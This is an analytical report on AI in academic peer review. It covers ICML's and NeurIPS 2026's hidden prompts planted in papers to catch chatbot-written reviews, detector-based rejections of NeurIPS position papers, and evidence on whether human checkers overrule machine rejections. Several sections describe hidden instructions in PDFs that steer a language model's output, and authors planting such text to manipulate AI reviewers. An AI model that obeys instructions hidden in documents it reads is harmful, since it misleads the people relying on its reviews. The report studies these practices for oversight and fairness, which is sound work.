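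The penalty also fell on co-authors. ICML papers had at least three authors on average, so the 497 rejections probably affected a thousand or more places on author lists, not counting the reviewers' own. The co-authors had not broken the ban and could have done little to stop a colleague from breaking it, since they could not read the colleague's reviews of other papers and ICML's rules let only the reviewer see which policy applied to that reviewer.

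The organisers' account does not address these co-authors directly, but ICML had warned before the conference that it might reject all of a reviewer's papers if that reviewer failed in their duties. In the end it rejected only papers for which the offender was the nominated reciprocal reviewer. (The argmin post wrongly describes the penalty as covering every paper the person had co-authored.) The argument for punishing the paper is that its authors had promised a reviewer in return for having it reviewed, and a reviewer with nothing at stake has little reason to keep that promise. The penalty also encourages authors to nominate someone reliable.

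This is a decent argument for some collective penalty, but a weaker one for rejection. If the 497 papers were typical, about 130 would have been accepted. The penalty was also uneven, since 108 reviewers did the same thing but lost no papers. ICML could instead have required the authors to provide a replacement reviewer, or barred the offender from submitting the next year, as some survey respondents suggested. A ban would have spared most co-authors but left current submissions unaffected, so it might have deterred fewer people.

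It is also unclear how much the violations affected decisions. Kim, Deng and colleagues took papers whose authors allowed either policy and switched a random 10% of them to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were nearly identical. This suggests that limited use of language models had little effect on outcomes. The comparison does not show that pasting a review from a chatbot is harmless, because the permissive policy banned that too, and many reviewers in both groups broke their rules. The organisers' case for the rejections therefore depends mainly on the reviewers' broken promise, since nobody has shown that the flagged reviews would have led to worse decisions.

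### NeurIPS 2026 uses the trap

NeurIPS adopted the method for its 2026 reviewing after Shah shared it with the organisers. The conference lets reviewers use chatbots for background research but bans them from uploading papers, because that breaches confidentiality. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the hidden instructions told models to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper".

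Some reviewers found the instructions without using a chatbot. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents to review them, which makes some hidden text visible. Auer found an instruction in the first of eight assigned papers, assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers, and initially rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the flag after finding an instruction in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit.

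In this case the trap led the reviewer, not the software, to a false positive. The mistake was reasonable, because hidden instructions from authors are a known form of cheating and a reviewer who finds one can't easily tell who put it there. Reiter warns authors not to plant even harmless traps, since some venues may reject any paper that contains hidden instructions.

Auer thinks other papers may have been rejected in the same way. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it replied to every reviewer who noticed the instructions and asked them not to penalise the paper. This helps only if reviewers report the instructions, because the organisers can't correct a score they don't know was lowered for that reason. NeurIPS could have told all reviewers beforehand that papers might contain hidden text from the organisers, but the committee said discussing the instructions in detail would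 make them less effective. ICML's trap still caught hundreds of people even though they could have known about it, so a general warning might not have made the instructions much less effective.

The error rate calculated for ICML applies only if phrases are chosen at random from a huge set. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four NeurIPS papers assigned to her and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. If the phrases were also the same, that error rate would not apply, because a reviewer who habitually writes "The claims of the paper" could match a fixed list in every review. NeurIPS may well have used several phrases together or varied them in ways that Atito did not see. If it did not, the people checking its flags would have a much harder job than ICML's, because they could not assume that a match meant a chatbot had written the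 text.

### Missing appeal results

ICLR's retrospective gives no number of appeals or reversals. ICML's account describes no appeal route and gives no count of the accused who disputed the finding. Neither conference has reported how many flags its checkers dismissed. Without these figures, readers cannot calculate the precision of either tool or tell how often people corrected it.

Such figures would take little effort to publish and would be informative. If ICLR's area chairs dismissed half the flags and the program chairs then dismissed almost none of the rest, future conferences could reasonably drop the later readings. If ICML's checkers found no reviewers who had merely quoted the hidden text, the case for inspecting every review would be weaker, though NeurIPS reviewers' experience suggests that some people notice such text.

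Appeals would still be a better test of ICLR's check than of ICML's. An author whose genuine reference was flagged can quickly prove that it exists by sending a link, but a reviewer who denies using a chatbot has no comparable proof. Few successful appeals at ICML could therefore mean either that almost nobody was wrongly accused or that innocent reviewers had no way to prove their innocence.

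## NeurIPS 2026 position papers: rejection by detector score

Authors in the NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track also had trouble proving their innocence, but they were accused over their own papers. A position paper argues for a view about the field, for instance that researchers should test models differently, instead of reporting new results. The track required people to write the final paper substantially themselves and limited AI to copy-editing or similarly minor work on the text. Authors could use AI in the research behind the paper. When they submitted, they had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

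On June 2, 2026, the track's chairs announced that they had run the submissions through Pangram, the detector behind the 21% figure for ICLR's reviews. Their post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026), reports that they rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and would reject another 123 unless the authors proved they had complied. The chairs relied mainly on the detector's score, and for 77 papers they list no other evidence. By contrast, ICLR had at least three people look at each paper that its reference checker flagged, and ICML used no generic AI-text detector, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

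### From passages to a score for the paper

Pangram is a language model trained to classify text. It splits a document into passages, by default about 250 to 350 words long, and gives each a number between 0 and 1. The chairs counted a passage as AI-generated if its number exceeded 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages counted as AI-generated.

The chairs describe the score as a probability, but *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's documentation for this version, describes it as a measure of how much AI assisted with the text. Scores up to 0.25 mean human, the next two bands mean light and moderate assistance, and 0.75 or more means AI. A score of 0.8 therefore means that a passage looks mostly machine-written, not that there is an 80% chance a machine wrote it. The top band can also include text that a person wrote and a model then heavily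 rewrote, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), which documents an earlier version. The chairs also warn that a score of 100% does not mean AI wrote every word.

Passage length affects the score because the detector gives each passage a single label. If a 6,000-word paper alternates 200 words from a chatbot with 100 words by the author, every 300-word passage is two-thirds machine-written, and the detector might flag all 20, for a score of 100%. With 100-word passages, it could flag 40 of 60, for a score of 67%.

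The chairs worried about this and tried shorter passages. They also had ChatGPT write ten position papers to see how many the detector would still flag.

| Passage length | Submissions scoring 50% or more | Submissions scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 100% | ChatGPT's papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words (default) | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% | 7 of 10 |
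| About 50 words | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0 of 10 |

They settled on 100 words. This technical setting cut the share of submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%, a difference of nearly 300 papers.

Some of that drop must come from the detector missing machine-written text, since a short passage gives it less text to analyze. If every submission above 90% had been entirely machine-written, catching 7 in 10 would have reduced the share to about 30%. The further fall to 12.7% suggests that many papers were mixtures. But the evidence is weak, because seven out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 35%, which would explain nearly the whole drop.

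A detector's result for a single passage can also be misleading. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer says he ran an old essay of about 5,000 words through Pangram after a reader accused him of using AI. By his account, Pangram labeled the whole essay human but one 300-word section entirely AI-written, both with high confidence. When he split that section into smaller pieces, Pangram labeled them human. A paper's score is safer than a verdict on one passage because a high score requires the detector to flag nearly all of the paper's passages.

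### Who was rejected

The chairs rejected 178 papers without the ordinary right to appeal:

- 77 papers scored at least 90%, and the chairs needed no further evidence.
- 79 scored at least 80%, and either an author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above that threshold, or an author already had another desk rejection.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and the authors had said that they used no AI or had not declared any use.

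Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% and had none of these additional grounds. Their authors had until June 15 to supply evidence that they had followed the rule.

Those 123 papers are 12.7% of submissions. The same share scored 90% or more with 100-word passages, but these are different sets of papers. About 123 papers therefore scored at least 90%, yet the chairs list only 77 in the group that needed no further evidence. They do not explain the gap. The most likely reason is that they counted papers with additional grounds in the other two groups, in which case around 46 of those 101 papers also scored at least 90%.

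Any fixed threshold separates papers that hardly differ. In a 6,000-word paper, 54 flagged passages out of 60 meant a score of 90% and rejection without appeal. With 53 flagged, the author could have sent evidence.

The chairs called their thresholds conservative, which was clearly true in one respect. With the shorter passages, the detector flagged at least half of the text in about 600 papers, but only 301 of them faced any consequence. The other 300 or so went on to reviewers, although many of them may also have broken a rule that people must substantially write the paper.

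### What the tests say about human writing

To estimate false positives, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. The 159 papers predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher.

Finding no errors in 159 papers does not show that the error rate is zero. By the rule of three, if a test of n cases finds no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, is about 5%. For 159 papers, 3/n is 1.9%. The chairs cite internal and external audits that put Pangram's error rate below 0.1%. Their own control is consistent with that figure but far too small to confirm it, which would have taken about 3,000 papers without an error. Across 969 submissions, a rate of 1.9% would mean up to 18 wrongly flagged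 papers, and 0.1% would mean about one.

Larger tests support the lower figure. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the chairs' version of the detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested a later version on web pages from a control period. The last column uses the same 95% standard as the rule of three.

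| Test | Texts | Wrongly flagged | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS control | 159 papers | 0 | 1.9% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0 | 1.0% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 1 | 0.09% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 | 0.03% |
| Masrour and colleagues (the vendor) | 62,971 academic texts | about 13 | 0.03% |

The chairs' 0.75 cut-off also helps limit false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on older essays when only Pangram's "AI" label counted as a detection, but many more when texts labeled mixed also counted.

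However, the chairs ran the 159 papers with the default passages but rejected submissions on scores from 100-word passages, and they report no control for that setting. Shorter passages lowered scores in the track itself, so they probably did not create many false positives, but rerunning the same 159 papers with 100-word passages would have settled the question with little effort.

The company also warns that reference lists, bullet points and dense equations are more likely than ordinary prose to cause false positives, and it prefers plain text to PDFs. The chairs do not say whether they removed these elements, but this is a minor worry because the FAccT papers presumably contained plenty of them too.

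All of this makes it very unlikely that Pangram would give a high score to a paper whose authors used no AI.

### The untested case: permitted editing

The track let authors use AI for copy-editing, so a compliant paper in 2026 might differ from anything in the table. To test this, the chairs took one random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 edit it in various ways. They considered proofreading and light copy-editing clearly permissible and called four other uses borderline: heavy line editing, reorganising the argument, translation, and revision in which the author and the model take turns.

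Pangram flagged none of the permissible edits but flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as having the model write a passage from a one-sentence plan. It also never flagged a passage of which AI had written 20% or less.

Finding no errors in only ten passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to 26% for any one kind of editing. An author who has AI polish one section probably has it polish the rest with the same prompt, so a detector that misjudges one passage may misjudge most of them. That could push a whole paper to 90%, which even a 26% error rate would hardly ever do if errors were independent across passages.

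Karr and colleagues found a much higher rate. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, although it had flagged none of the originals. It flagged 80% of the edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

The chairs' wording leaves unclear whether their "permissible" edits included heavy line editing. If they did, the two results are hard to reconcile. At a rate of 64%, the chance of no flags in ten passages would be about 1 in 30,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Karr and colleagues used an older version of Pangram, a different editing model and a cut-off of 0.5. They asked the model for better, more human-sounding prose and did not limit it to grammar. Any of these differences could matter, though Karr and colleagues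 found that moving the cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 changed little.

Their prompt probably went beyond copy-editing, so many of the texts they edited might have broken the track's rule anyway. But nobody knows how much editing it takes before Pangram flags a passage. An author could reasonably have thought that asking a chatbot to improve each paragraph was copy-editing.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) object more generally, in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, that detectors estimate whether a model wrote the text, whereas most venues have rules about what the model may do. A detector can flag a polished review but miss one by a reviewer who uploaded the confidential manuscript to a chatbot and then wrote every word themselves. They accept that a detector suits a rule against AI-generated text itself. The position-paper rule comes close to that, so their objection has less force here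 than at most venues, but it still applies to the borderline uses.

A detector also provides little evidence of whose ideas a paper contains. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested a newer version of Pangram and found no false positives on fully human documents, but did not score it on documents in which AI had written up a person's ideas. The chairs' rule also forbids such papers, yet the evidence they later requested from authors was mostly about where the ideas came from.

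### Who escapes

Authors who broke the rule faced different risks of detection depending on which model they used. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite abstracts and found that Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026. Muse-Glimmer came out after the June rejections, so it did not affect them. But a conference that reuses this version of the detector could miss most text from a popular new model. Pangram retired the version at the end of September.

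Authors can also run their text through a "humaniser", a tool that rewrites it to evade detectors. In the Notre Dame experiment by Karr and colleagues, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites still triggered Pangram after being humanised. Pangram (2026) reports that the version the chairs used catches twice as many humanised texts as the one in that experiment, which would still leave most of them undetected. A score-based rule is therefore most likely to catch people who did not try to hide their use of AI, including those who thought they were complying.

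### Circular evidence

Some of the additional grounds for rejection, which were meant to strengthen the case against a paper, also depend on the detector. Suppose an author submits two papers, which score 92% and 82%. The first score is enough for rejection on its own. That rejection then counts as evidence against the second paper, which loses its chance to appeal. If something about the author's prose or editing habits causes Pangram to score both papers too high, the rule counts one error as two pieces of evidence.

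The chairs also lowered the threshold to 50% for authors who said they had used no AI. They presumably reasoned that a score that high showed the declaration to be false. This assumes that the score is right, and an author who had used no AI would have made the same declaration. A paper could score 75% and still go to review if its author admitted to some AI use, but it was rejected at 50% if the author denied any.

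This is easier to defend than the rule about other rejections, although it looks perverse. None of the papers in the FAccT control, which had no AI involvement, reached 50%. If an author claims to have used no AI at all, that control and the larger tests apply directly, and they make an honest denial with such a score very unlikely. This does not hold for authors who left the declaration blank, because they may have used AI for permitted editing. The chairs put both kinds of author in the same group of 22.

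A broader charge is that the chairs' argument is circular, because their evidence of widespread AI writing comes from the same detector whose verdicts it is supposed to justify. The chairs answer this fairly well by comparing conferences. With default passages, 11.9% of the track's submissions scored at least 90% in 2025, and 42.7% did in 2026. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share rose from 0.8% to 9.3%. A detector that mistook academic prose for AI writing would have flagged the older papers as well. These figures are good evidence that AI writing increased, but they cannot show that any particular author broke the rule.

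Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would also have a venue decide, before it sees any cases, how many false accusations it will tolerate. The chairs seem to have run the detector first, found the share of high scores surprising, and only then changed the passage length and adopted thresholds. The change of passage length favoured authors, so there is no sign that the chairs adjusted the method to catch more people. But they never stated an error rate for the final rule.

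### Why authors had to prove their case

The chairs put the burden of proof on authors for several reasons. They argue that AI-generated prose is often slick but can drift from what the authors meant, and that submitting it shifts the work of checking it to reviewers. They see little benefit to the field from such prose, particularly in papers whose purpose is to argue a point. Authors who use AI heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule, and the chairs think it wrong to make the research community tell them apart. They believe authors who choose to use AI extensively should keep records of how they used it.

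This is reasonable for the future, and the chairs expect such records to become standard. It is harder on authors who wrote their papers before they knew what evidence they would need. They had agreed to follow the rule, but not to keep proof that they had followed it.

The 123 authors who could respond had to send a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history. They had to mark three versions: one from before they used AI, the one just after AI's largest edits, and the one they submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits added no substance and that people had checked the text afterwards. The chairs said they would consider well-argued alternatives.

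A version history is better evidence than a score, because a person can read it and judge what changed. If the argument is complete in the first version and later edits only improve the wording, the author has a strong case. Karr and colleagues also recommend that institutions look at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation.

But an honest author who writes in a desktop program and overwrites the file may have no history to show. The three points also assume that the author used AI, so an author who used none would have to rely on the exception for alternatives. Dishonest authors can fake a history by pasting in chatbot text in stages or retyping it. This takes effort, so it would probably deter people who submit many papers at once more than someone with a single paper. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia add that such records expose how a person thinks and works, which is a real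 drawback even for authors who have done nothing wrong.

An author whose paper scored 85% could appeal by sending a complete history and keep the paper, but an author whose paper scored 91% ordinarily could not, even with equally good records. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that a detector's result should never be enough on its own for a sanction, partly because the accused cannot rebut a number. The chairs offered the 178 no regular way to rebut the score.

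There appears to be no public count of the appeals or of how many succeeded. In October, Nakajima and Mizuno still gave June's figure of 178 rejections. The outcomes would be unusually informative because the detector was fairly confident about the 123 papers and people then examined other evidence. If nearly all the authors who sent histories succeeded, the thresholds for outright rejection would look much less safe.

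### Whether a person read the papers

The chairs do not say whether anyone read each paper before rejecting it. They describe analyses of the detector, thresholds and supporting evidence such as declarations, and promise that the track's team will review whatever appellants send. People certainly designed the rule and took responsibility for it, but human sign-off also requires a named person to have examined each case. By contrast, NeurIPS said in an update on the 2025 track that it had considered every desk-rejected paper in two independent passes.

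The 123 authors were in a better position. The chairs had not yet rejected their papers, so reviewing an author's evidence before June 15 would count as sign-off. If an author sent no evidence, the paper would be rejected, possibly without anyone having opened it.

Pangram itself advises more caution than the chairs showed. Its *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) tells customers that no single threshold calls for action in every case, and that scores above 60% often justify a conversation with the writer. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tried Pangram on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022. The detector flagged none of them, but the Guild still warned against using any detector as the sole basis for a decision.

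Reading the 178 rejected papers at ten minutes each would have taken only about 30 hours, or six hours for each of the five chairs and assistant chairs. A detector's flag gives a reader little to check. According to The Decoder, the company's chief executive, Max Spero, describes the tool as essentially a black box that cannot explain in detail why it flags a text. But a person who opened the paper could still notice that the software had garbled the PDF, or find invented references and leftover chatbot phrases.

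Letting all 178 authors send a version history would have given a reader evidence to check. At half an hour each, examining the histories would take at most 89 hours. Suppose 5% of the rejections were wrong and examining the histories would reverse nine in ten of those mistakes. The chairs would then spend about 11 hours for each paper saved, which seems worthwhile for an annual conference that did not let authors move a paper to another track. At an error rate of 1%, they would spend about 56 hours per paper saved, and they could fairly say that this was too much. The actual time would probably be lower in both cases, because most authors who had let a chatbot write the paper would have no convincing history to send.

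## Whether human checkers correct the machine

A checker who opens a paper because a detector scored it 91% already knows the software's result. The estimated value of a check depends heavily on how often the checker disagrees when the software is wrong. In the invented example, the screening tool wrongly flagged 196 compliant papers. For the same 96 hours of reading, a checker who clears 90% of them leaves about 20 wrong rejections, and one who clears 30% leaves about 137.

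Automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's judgement when one should question it, can lead a checker to confirm a wrong flag or miss a fault the tool did not flag. Anchoring is a subtler bias, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive, such as a score at the top of the page. A checker can question the tool's judgement and still end up closer to it than they would have without seeing it.

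Researchers often measure this pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose an editor would give a paper 6 out of 10, the software gives it 3, and the editor settles on 4.5, which puts a weight of 0.5 on the software's score. If the venue rejects papers below 5, the editor has confirmed a rejection they would not have made alone. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because averaging two equally good and independent judgements usually improves accuracy. But the editor's signature looks like independent confirmation when half of the judgement came from the software. People typically move less than this, only about 30% of the way towards advice, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026).

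### What experiments show

No published experiment appears to have had editors confirm or overturn a machine's rejections of manuscripts. Self-reports are a poor substitute, including those of the AAAI-26 committee members who told Biswas and colleagues that the AI reviews had not changed their evaluations. The best evidence comes from studies of people doing similar work.

The closest case is a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for socially useful start-ups. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 people screen 48 entries to a health competition, making 3,002 decisions in total. Screeners saw the entry alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail it, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

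In the working-paper version, Lane and Boussioux (2025) report that screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with GPT-4's recommendation, and that the effect was strongest when it recommended rejection. This is a bad sign for human sign-off, which usually covers rejections. Expertise did not help much, since an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), found similar effects among the 72 experts and the 156 other screeners.

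The AI still improved decisions on average, judged by experts' ratings of the entries. The rationale did not add to this improvement and may have eliminated it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) interprets a 2026 version of the study as showing that only the recommendation without a rationale beat unaided screening.

The figures that matter most for sign-off come from Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting entries that experts rated highly, screeners overruled it 80% of the time if they saw only its recommendation, and 40% of the time if they also saw its rationale. Ayoubi did not say how many such entries there were, but there cannot have been many, because there were only 48 entries in total. It is also not clear how often screeners without AI help passed the same entries, so some of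 the failures to overrule GPT-4 may be ordinary disagreement about merit.

The table applies these rates to the invented conference. It assumes that the checker never wrongly clears a paper that broke the rule.

| Share of wrong flags the checker clears | Wrong rejections left | Share of all rejections that are wrong | Checking time per paper saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 5% | 33 minutes |
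| 80% (MIT Solve, bare recommendation) | 39 | 9% | 37 minutes |
| 40% (MIT Solve, with rationale) | 118 | 24% | 73 minutes |
| 30% | 137 | 27% | 98 minutes |
| No check | 196 | 34% | – |

Even the 30% checker saves 59 papers, and the tradeoff is fairly reasonable. But more than a quarter of the rejections are still wrong, and an author who learned that a person had confirmed each rejection would probably expect far fewer errors.

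In a smaller medical experiment, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image samples, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but wrong AI estimates turned correct answers into incorrect ones at a rate of about 7%, within the 6–11% range of earlier medical studies. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, which the experiment could not measure because the experts never repeated the task without AI.

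On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Experts under time pressure relied on the AI more. They reversed correct answers no more often than other experts, but made larger errors when they did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, whereas at MIT Solve expertise made little difference. Perhaps experience helps more with a narrow visual task than with judging whether an unfamiliar project is promising.

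### The "la Caixa" grant pilot

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has people recheck a machine's proposed rejections in live competitions, though for grant proposals rather than manuscripts (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*). The Foundation trained three language models on past proposals and their review scores. If all three put a new proposal in the bottom class, two people who have served on earlier selection committees read it, knowing that the software has marked it for removal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes on to full review.

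The Foundation first tested this in secret alongside its 2022 competition, while every eligible proposal went through the usual selection. This is an excellent design because it shows what would have happened to the proposals that the software and readers removed.

The three models agreed on flagging 116 of 546 proposals, and the readers chose to keep 30 of those. None of the 30 reached the final interviews in the real competition, but the readers confirmed the removal of a flagged proposal that later won a grant. They also received 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and would have removed one that won a grant.

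The check therefore corrected no errors, as measured by who won grants. Readers rescued 30 proposals, none of which won, and failed to rescue a flagged one that did. There were only two missed winners, and winning a grant is a rough measure of merit. Both proposals were unlike those the programme usually funds, and reviewers in the real competition had mixed views of the flagged one. But models trained on past results are likely to undervalue unusual proposals, so the Foundation most needs its readers for those.

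The live rounds followed, with the 2025 figures coming from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*:

| Competition | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued | Share of flags overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (hidden trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 36% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 38% |

These readers often overrule the software, but that does not show that they are finding its mistakes. About 80 proposals reach the interviews each year, so if the 65 proposals rescued in the first two rounds had been typical, around ten would have got that far. Only one did, and it won no grant. The models were probably right about most of the rescued proposals, and the readers were being cautious, as the Foundation wants them to be. The Foundation tells them that sending a weak proposal to review does much less harm than losing a good one.

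Nobody knows how many proposals were wrongly removed in the live rounds, because no one reviewed the removed proposals further. The savings are modest, as the process removed only 76 proposals in 2025, or 11% of the total. Many of the readers doubted that this was worth the effort, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening.

The readers also said that knowing an algorithm had already discarded a proposal made it hard to approach neutrally. The Foundation replied that if it hid this, the readers would have to do a full review instead of looking for a reasonable doubt. Both points seem right. A quick check takes little work partly because the reader starts from the machine's conclusion, but starting there also makes the check unreliable.

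### Reviewers who judged first

At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews to receive feedback from a system of five language models (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the feedback might suggest making a vague criticism specific, point to a passage that already answered a question, or suggest rewording an unprofessional remark. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and it played no part in decisions on papers.

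Reviewers revised 27% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words, and researchers who did not know which version they were reading found them clearer and more informative.

Ignoring the feedback took no effort, whereas revising a review did, so the other 73% of reviewers were not necessarily resisting automation bias. Sign-off reverses this, because an editor can agree with the software in one click but has to read the paper to disagree. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the trial, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper. That independence is useful when the software is wrong, but it also makes a reviewer who has misread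 the paper less likely to correct the mistake.

NeurIPS set up a more ambitious experiment for 2026, with reviewers and authors who consented to take part. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns a participating reviewer to one of three conditions:

- The reviewer works without AI assistance.
- The reviewer can question a language model inside the reviewing platform, with minimal guidance.
- The reviewer can use the model with more structured guidance.

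Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition, and the platform logs all of the reviewers' questions and the model's responses. The principal investigator is Joydeep Biswas, who also led the AAAI-26 study. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

Random assignment matters here because reviewers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an analysis in which papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and 4.9 points higher among borderline papers. The researchers had to infer which reviews involved AI, and lenient reviewers may use it more. The randomised trial at ICML found almost no effect on decisions, but it compared policies on AI use, and many reviewers broke them.

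The NeurIPS measure of success has a weakness, since area chairs may reward longer reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that ICML's area chairs rated longer reviews more highly, and they cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews padded with useless text. The NeurIPS logs may therefore be more informative than the ratings. If somebody checks the model's criticisms against the papers, the logs could show how often reviewers repeated false ones.

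### Making the check real

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to keep human oversight from becoming a formality, such as an independent first judgement, written reasons and a manageable workload. Experiments support some of these, while others are sensible guesses.

The most direct evidence supports having people judge before they see the machine's answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes research by Bansal and colleagues in which people working with an AI did worse if they saw its answer and rationale before trying the problem themselves. For sign-off, an editor would record a view of the paper before opening the machine's score, then explain any change. This takes little time when the question is whether a reference exists, but forming an independent view of a paper's merit takes most of the time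 that the software was supposed to save. Judging first also doesn't remove the problem, since the pathology experts had judged every image alone and still reversed some correct answers.

A venue can at least hide the machine's rationale, which needs no extra resources. At MIT Solve, checkers overruled twice as many bad rejections when the rationale was hidden. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) similarly reports that, in a study of physicians and laypeople, explanations sometimes did more harm than good. But checkers still need to know where to look. An editor can verify a specific claim such as "Reference 14 does not appear in any database", but tends to simply agree with a fluent paragraph on why the contribution is incremental.

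Moderate evidence supports giving checkers enough time. Time pressure made the pathology experts rely more on the AI. At MIT Solve, screeners who clicked around more before deciding on the AI's rejections for factual reasons were more likely to overrule them. The MIT Solve result is only a correlation, and screeners who already doubted the AI may have clicked more to look for grounds to overrule it.

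Asking checkers to explain their decisions in writing seems useful, but none of these studies tested it. Venues should ask for a reason whether the checker agrees or disagrees with the software, because asking only for disagreements makes agreement easier. The reason should also refer to something in the manuscript, or a tired checker will paraphrase the software's output.

A second reader helps most if one person's doubt is enough to stop a rejection. Two independent readers who each clear 30% of wrong flags would together clear 51% under that rule, but only 9% if both had to agree to overrule the tool. Readers who have seen the same flag are not fully independent, so the real gain is smaller. At "la Caixa", two readers agreed to remove each of the two proposals that won grants. ICLR's three readings were not fully independent either if the later readers knew what the earlier ones had decided.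 Having the same AI act as the second reader would be even worse. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which an AI checked its own critique and found nothing wrong with it.

Records of how often people overrule the tool are easy to keep. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for employers who screen applicants with AI, asks how they log such decisions. But an override rate of 2% could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking its decisions.

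A venue could test whether its checkers correct the machine by adding 30 papers it knows to be compliant to the pile of proposed rejections and counting how many the checkers clear. At ten minutes per paper, this takes five hours, and 30 papers are enough to tell a checker who clears 90% from one who clears 30%. The venue should tell checkers that the pile contains planted papers, and it has to remove them before any letters go out. The 13 unflagged proposals at "la Caixa" served as a small test of this kind, and revealed a mistake that would not have shown up in the rate at which checkers overrule the machine.

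Planted cases may also keep people alert, though none of these studies measured that. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes researchers' argument that people find it harder to stay vigilant as AI improves, because they must put effort into checking output that is almost always right. With a tool like Hum's, where perhaps one proposed rejection in 77 is wrong, adding eight sound papers to every 77 proposed rejections would raise the share that should be cleared to about one in nine. The eight added papers would take an extra 80 minutes to read.

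### Who takes the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that a nominal sign-off can be worse than none, because it shifts the blame for an error to a person without making the error less likely. In a paper cited by *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), M. C. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. An area chair who signs 60 rejections in an evening takes the blame for a tool and a deadline that other people chose. Wharton says that companies can create an illusion of control when they require a "human in the loop" without changing incentives or accountability.

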